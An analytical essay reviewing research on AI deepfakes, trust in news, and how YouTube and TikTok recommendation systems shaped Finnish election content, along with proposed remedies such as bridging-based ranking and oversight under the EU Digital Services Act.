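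The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) runs a team that analyses suspected deepfakes, and in about a third of its cases someone had called authentic material AI-generated. The team sees only disputed material, so the figure can't be applied to recordings in general. Such accusations can also come from people who aren't politicians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on the war in Sudan, argues that people reject unwelcome but accurate information by assuming that it might be a deepfake.

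### Whether general distrust is "certain"

The interview writer's prediction of general distrust goes further than the liar's dividend. Experiments find an effect in that direction. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants clearly labelled AI-generated videos, then showed everyone videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos doubted the genuine ones more and were less confident in their own judgement. The study was small and measured only immediate reactions, but it suggests that labels meant to protect trust may not prevent this doubt.

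In a much larger experiment, described in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) gave 17,199 readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung one of two picture quizzes in early 2025. One group tried to tell AI-generated images from real photographs and on average got only 28% of the answers right. The other group tried to say where photographs were taken and got 88% right. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in every news source the survey asked about, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. Trust fell by an average of just 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.1 in the team's working paper.

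Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. The researchers explain this with a simple model in which each outlet gives readers a noisy signal of the truth. AI adds noise Δ to most outlets' signals, but a trustworthy outlet can limit the increase to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Readers trust that outlet less than before, but it becomes more valuable relative to other outlets.

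Nearly all the participants subscribed to a respected newspaper, so they had a credible news source to turn to. Slovaks who distrust all their media may react differently. The quiz was also a single lesson in how hard AI images are to spot, which is different from seeing fakes in a social media feed for months. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, the difference in concern had disappeared.

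Public worry is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence, since Knuutila's 142-country study found no clear link between worry and experts' ratings of misinformation. A rise in reported worry would not show that people have seen more fakes or stopped believing real recordings.

"Certain" is therefore too strong a word for the loss of trust in authentic media, which was small or short-lived in these experiments. The word better fits the writer's other prediction, that people will argue more and more about what is AI-generated, since people were already doing so in WITNESS's cases.

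## Recommendation algorithms and the responses he proposes

How many people see a post, genuine or fake, depends largely on the software that ranks it. Knuutila argues that rewarding emotional reactions leads to angrier posts and campaigns. His argument depends on a feedback loop. An angry post collects reactions, the software treats them as a sign of interest and shows the post to more people, and some of those people react too. Campaign staff can see which of their posts reach the most people, so they write more like them.

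Ranking also matters more than it used to. According to the FCAI article, platforms first showed people posts from their friends, then posts from accounts they followed, and now show them posts that software picks from outside their network. A politician with many followers can therefore no longer count on reaching them.

### Angry reactions in the 2019 election

The Finnish evidence comes from "Viral anger and sticky laughter" (a rough translation of the title), a 2020 chapter by Knuutila and Salla-Maaria Laaksonen in a Ministry of Justice volume on the 2019 parliamentary election. The correlation the chapter reports could have arisen without the ranking system, since a party with angry and devoted supporters would collect many angry reactions and shares even if Facebook showed posts chronologically. The reactions are also ambiguous, because an "anger" click can come from a supporter who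 shares the politician's grievance or from an opponent who dislikes the post. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to compare feeds with and without the extra weight for reactions, which would normally require Facebook's cooperation.

Similar patterns appear in other countries, so the Finnish one is unlikely to be a coincidence. Gerbaudo, De Falco and colleagues studied Facebook pages in Italy, France, Spain and Germany during the 2019 European election campaign, and found that right-wing populists received significantly more "angry" reactions per post. *‘More than a feeling’*, a paper on the Norwegian, Swedish and Danish elections of 2021 and 2022, links "angry" reactions to more sharing and "love" reactions to less. Populist parties gained most from this, particularly the Sweden Democrats and Norway's Progress Party. The result supports Knuutila's emphasis on anger,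 because "love" should also have increased sharing if any strong emotion were enough. But people decide for themselves what to share, and reaction counts do not show what the ranking software did.

There is even less evidence that the algorithm makes politicians angrier. Testing that would require posts by the same politicians from before and after Facebook's 2017 change, but these studies cover only later campaigns. Knuutila's account of how politicians learn is plausible but still a hypothesis.

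### What YouTube recommended in 2024

In their audit of the Finnish presidential election, Knuutila and colleagues studied YouTube's recommendations using ten small computers placed in volunteers' homes around the country. Every day from 24 January to 11 February 2024, the computers searched YouTube for 77 political terms, chosen to cover the questions in two popular voting advice apps. They recorded ten results for each search and ten "up next" recommendations for each result.

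Finns Party politicians appeared in the titles or descriptions of 6.4% of the search results but 19.3% of the first recommendations. The first recommendation matters most because it plays automatically if autoplay is on. The party's presidential candidate, Jussi Halla-aho, appeared in 4.7% of search results and 12.4% of first recommendations, while Pekka Haavisto of the Greens appeared in 4.1% and 1.9%. Alexander Stubb of the centre-right National Coalition Party also did well, with 9.3% of first recommendations. *New report*, by CheckFirst, the Finnish company that ran the audit with Faktabaari, describes "right-wing voices" in general as over-represented.

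The threefold jump for the Finns Party somewhat overstates the party bias, because first recommendations named politicians of any kind much more often than search results did (30.3% compared with 12.4%). Among videos that named a politician, the share naming someone from the Finns Party rose from about 52% to about 64%. The result also depends heavily on four videos with Halla-aho or the party leader Riikka Purra in the title, which account for 12 of the 19.3 percentage points. One was a six-year-old interview on an anonymous channel with about 500 subscribers. It had well over 200,000 views, many of which probably came from YouTube's recommendations.

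Knuutila and colleagues point out that many videos with a politician's name in the title show politicians in a bad light. They suggest that YouTube chose these videos because they gain views quickly and hold people's attention, but they don't try to explain the choice further. Halla-aho also has unusually active fans who make videos about him. YouTube's software seems to have widened an existing gap in the supply of videos, but the audit did not measure whether anger contributed.

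### Suggestions, labels and viral videos on TikTok

In *The TikTok Effect* (2024), Knuutila and Havula studied the searches that TikTok suggested around the European election of June 2024. They used one device to enter 104 political search terms every day from 3 to 11 June and record the suggestions. They also looked up every Finnish candidate and member of parliament, and various minorities. Most of the 104 terms produced nothing objectionable, but almost all the terms for minorities and genders produced hostile suggestions, such as "women to the kitchen" and "refugees out". In CheckFirst's press release about the audit, also titled *The TikTok effect*, Knuutila drew attention to the sexualised suggestions for the former prime minister Sanna Marin and to one that linked Haavisto with child abduction.

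Some of the suggestions came from hashtags that had only one to three posts. Anyone with a few fake accounts could probably get an insult suggested under an opponent's name, although the researchers did not try it. This kind of manipulation takes so few posts that generative AI would hardly make it easier.

TikTok had also promised to label election videos with a link to reliable information. Knuutila and Havula collected 1,265 posts that used at least one of three popular election hashtags, and found that TikTok had labelled 838 of them, or 66.2%. It labelled all 71 posts by the candidate Mika Aaltola but none of the 11 by Teosto, a copyright society. A shortage of staff may partly explain TikTok's problems in Finland, since only 34 of its 6,287 moderators in the EU spoke Finnish. The audit gives this share as 0.05%, but the correct figure is about 0.5%.

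The researchers then examined 3,093 videos by the 69 candidates who had posted at least ten times. They counted a video as viral if its views were exceptionally high for the account that posted it, and set the threshold so that 10% of all videos qualified.

| Topic of the video | Viral | Total | Share viral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cuts | 20 | 109 | 18.3% |
| Poverty and unemployment | 13 | 71 | 18.3% |
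| The government | 50 | 279 | 17.9% |
| Strikes and working life | 15 | 88 | 17.0% |
| Schools and children | 20 | 133 | 15.0% |
| Nature and forests | 7 | 117 | 6.0% |
| Immigration and refugees | 4 | 72 | 5.6% |
| Economy and enterprise | 7 | 163 | 4.3% |
| Security and Ukraine | 4 | 121 | 3.3% |
| Voting reminders | 2 | 103 | 1.9% |

The differences are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose these topics by looking for words that distinguished viral videos from the rest. The immigration figure is also uncertain, because even if immigration videos went viral at the average rate, a sample of 72 would contain four or fewer viral ones about one time in seven. The data therefore show that immigration had no special advantage, but not that TikTok limited the reach of immigration videos.

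Comparing each video with others from the same account creates another problem, because a candidate who drew a large audience every time by attacking immigration would have no viral videos. The party totals suggest that this method missed little, at least among candidates. Videos by Finns Party candidates got 3.5 million views in total, compared with 8 million for the Left Alliance and 12 million for the Social Democrats, though one popular candidate accounted for much of the Social Democratic total.

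This is hard to reconcile with the view that recommendation algorithms inevitably favour campaigns against immigration. It is easier to reconcile with Knuutila's argument about anger, because spending cuts and strikes were among the most bitter issues in Finnish politics that spring. Ranking systems may promote whatever people are currently angry about, which would usually help the opposition. The Finns Party was in opposition in 2019, but by 2024 it was in the government making the cuts. The YouTube results complicate this explanation, since the platform favoured the party's politicians while they were in power, and its most frequent first recommendation was an interview with Halla-aho about immigration and Russia. Knuutila and Havula did not measure the emotional tone of the videos, so their results are compatible with the anger argument but do not confirm it.

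Both audits are also limited because they collected YouTube recommendations and TikTok suggestions on devices with no user account or viewing history. Regular users get results that reflect what they have watched before. The figures on viral videos do not have this weakness, because they count views by real users. Neither audit studied generative AI or counted how many videos people had made with it.

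### Rewarding agreement across political groups

Knuutila himself recommends bridging-based ranking, the remedy in the interview article. In the YouTube audit, he and his colleagues call it promising and say it might broaden the range of political views people see.

Suppose post A gets 900 positive reactions from one political camp and 20 from another, while post B gets 300 and 250. A system that adds up reactions ranks A higher, by 920 to 550. A bridging system might instead multiply the two numbers and take the square root, which gives A a score of 134 and B a score of 274. Popularity within one camp still raises a post's score, but a post needs support from both to do well.

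Deciding what the camps are is difficult because Finland has many parties, and voters who agree about Russia may disagree about welfare. A justified complaint from a small minority might also rank poorly because few people outside the group care about it. Knuutila and colleagues value partisan argument as part of political culture, provided it is not deliberately misleading or hostile, but they don't explain how a bridging system would protect it.

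Companies also have little reason to adopt such a system if it reduces the time people spend on their platforms. To get around this, Gori suggests in *A recent study by SITRA on algorithms and democracy confirms the need* that the platform keep running the service but let users choose an independent, certified provider to select their posts. Bridging could then be one of several options, although the people who most enjoy angry posts would presumably be the least likely to choose it.

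Experiments with other changes to the feed give some reason for caution. In *Algorithms and Democracy*, a study for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) review experiments from 2023 in which researchers reduced like-minded content, showed posts chronologically or removed reshared posts. They conclude that such changes have limited long-term effects on polarisation and beliefs. None of these changes rewarded approval across political groups, so the experiments don't show that bridging would fail. They also can't test Knuutila's point about campaigning, because politicians have no reason to change their tone when an experiment alters a few people's feeds. They might if a platform changed the ranking for everyone.

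Bridging has an advantage against AI-made disinformation because nobody needs to work out how a post was made, which was very difficult with the Slovak recording. An influence operation could still try to manipulate the recommendations by running fake accounts in both camps. That is harder than supporting one side, but language models would make it easier to imitate the opposing camp.

### Moderating suggestions without removing posts

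Knuutila and Havula make three proposals to TikTok. They want it to moderate search suggestions, probably with some automation, and to stop drawing suggestions from hashtags unless many people have used them over a long period. They also suggest putting notes in users' feeds with links to election information and reminders to vote. This last idea fits their data particularly well, because candidates' own voting reminders almost never went viral. A notice that bypasses the ranking system would probably reach many more people.

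All three would leave the videos themselves online. Knuutila and Järvenpää (2022) had already warned, in *Sosiaalisen median moderointi ei ratkaise yhteiskunnallisia ongelmia* ("Moderating social media does not solve society's problems"), against laws that make platforms responsible for removing more content. A company that risks punishment for leaving a post up may find it safest to delete anything doubtful. They give the example of Novara Media, a small left-wing British outlet. YouTube closed its channel without warning in October 2021. The company admitted a mistake and restored the channel only after pressure from Novara's viewers, a kind of support that less well-known users can't count on.

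Knuutila and Järvenpää add that automated moderation often makes mistakes, which tend to hurt weaker groups, and that software may handle small languages such as Finnish poorly. Definitions of misinformation also change. Facebook systematically removed claims that the coronavirus came from a laboratory, then dropped the rule in May 2021 because the claim was not obviously false. Knuutila and Järvenpää accept that restrictions can be justified or even necessary, but they want people to treat moderation as a compromise that also does harm.

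Search suggestions are a good place to accept that compromise, because users can still type the words themselves if TikTok wrongly suppresses a suggestion. Google removed nearly all its suggestions for candidates' names during the Finnish presidential election, so suppressing them is technically possible. TikTok's attempts were less thorough. It had removed all suggestions for some slurs, but typing part of a slur still brought up longer phrases that contained it. In reply to the audit, the company said it invests heavily in election integrity and removes harmful searches.

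### Independent audits and the Digital Services Act

For researchers, Knuutila's main contribution is the method, which lets outsiders examine a platform without relying on data the company selects. Both audits call for further studies to see whether the same problems occur elsewhere. Sitra's study does some of this, and it avoids the problem of testing while logged out by using accounts. The Behavioural Insights Team carried out Sitra's audit, creating 24 simulated users aged 18 to 24 on Instagram, TikTok and X in Finland, France and Romania, and coding 1,719 political posts by hand. The study is not entirely independent of Knuutila's work, because his co-author Pipsa Havula was in Sitra's working group.

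Of the posts the team could classify politically, 58% were right-wing, 26% left-wing and 16% centrist. Even simulated users who had shown an interest only in left-wing politics saw 182 right-wing posts and 59 left-wing ones. These results broadly support the YouTube finding, but the political balance varied a great deal between feeds. Finnish TikTok feeds were fairly balanced, as Knuutila and Havula's results might suggest, while Finnish Instagram feeds leaned heavily right in one round and left in the next. Räsänen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overall imbalance comes from the algorithms, the supply of posts or users' preferences.

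The team identified 90 posts, or 5%, as clearly AI-generated and suspected AI in another 39. Many were not attempts to deceive, such as those showing gorillas telling offensive jokes or French politicians as rappers. Of the 90 posts, 56 were right-wing and 6 left-wing, and 18 contained hostile or hate speech. The true share may be higher, since the researchers could count only what they recognised. Even so, a perfect AI detector would have left the great majority of posts in these feeds untouched. Perfect fact-checking would have done the same, because only 3% of the posts were misinformation and 67% were opinion or entertainment. Knuutila's decision to concentrate on ranking therefore looks sensible, because ranking affects every post in the feed.

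Sitra's report also recommends clear labels on AI-generated political content, which Knuutila does not propose in the audits or the interview. TikTok's record with election labels suggests that this would be hard to do well. TikTok failed to label a third of the posts whose hashtags showed they were about the election, and deceptive AI content would be harder to identify because the people who make it won't disclose that they used AI.

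Knuutila makes only two proposals to regulators, both in the YouTube audit. The recommendations in the TikTok audit are for the company. He and his colleagues want platforms to publish the risk assessments they must make under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), or at least show them to researchers, fact-checkers and other independent experts. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and public debate, and allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

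Publication alone has achieved less than one might hope. Gori, who heads the European Digital Media Observatory, finds that the first reports use different methods, explain them poorly and reveal little about the risks the companies found. In them, the companies list many countermeasures and mostly blame malicious users, although the law also requires companies to examine the design of their own services. Knuutila's proposal would work better if the EU also specified what the reports must contain.

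His other idea is to adapt many European countries' rules for fair election coverage on radio and television. Knuutila and colleagues admit that applying the same rules to social media would be almost impossible, and ask instead for recommendations that are balanced and reflect the diversity of political debate online. They do not define balance, which could mean equal exposure for every candidate, or exposure in proportion to votes or to the number of available videos. These definitions would produce very different feeds. Their own audit used search results, which YouTube also ranks, as the standard of comparison.

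Enforcement has started to reach platform design. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok may have broken the DSA through addictive features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations. The case concerns users' health, not elections, but like Knuutila's complaint about ranking, it depends on regulators being able to challenge a recommendation system even when no individual post is illegal.

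Progress on data access has been slower. Article 40 of the DSA entitles approved researchers to data from the platforms. This data could help show whether YouTube's software favours certain politicians or reflects what people watch. Gori, writing after Sitra's study came out, says the access procedures still do not work for either public data or the private data reserved for approved researchers. Outsiders therefore still have to infer how a ranking system works from what it shows to simulated users.
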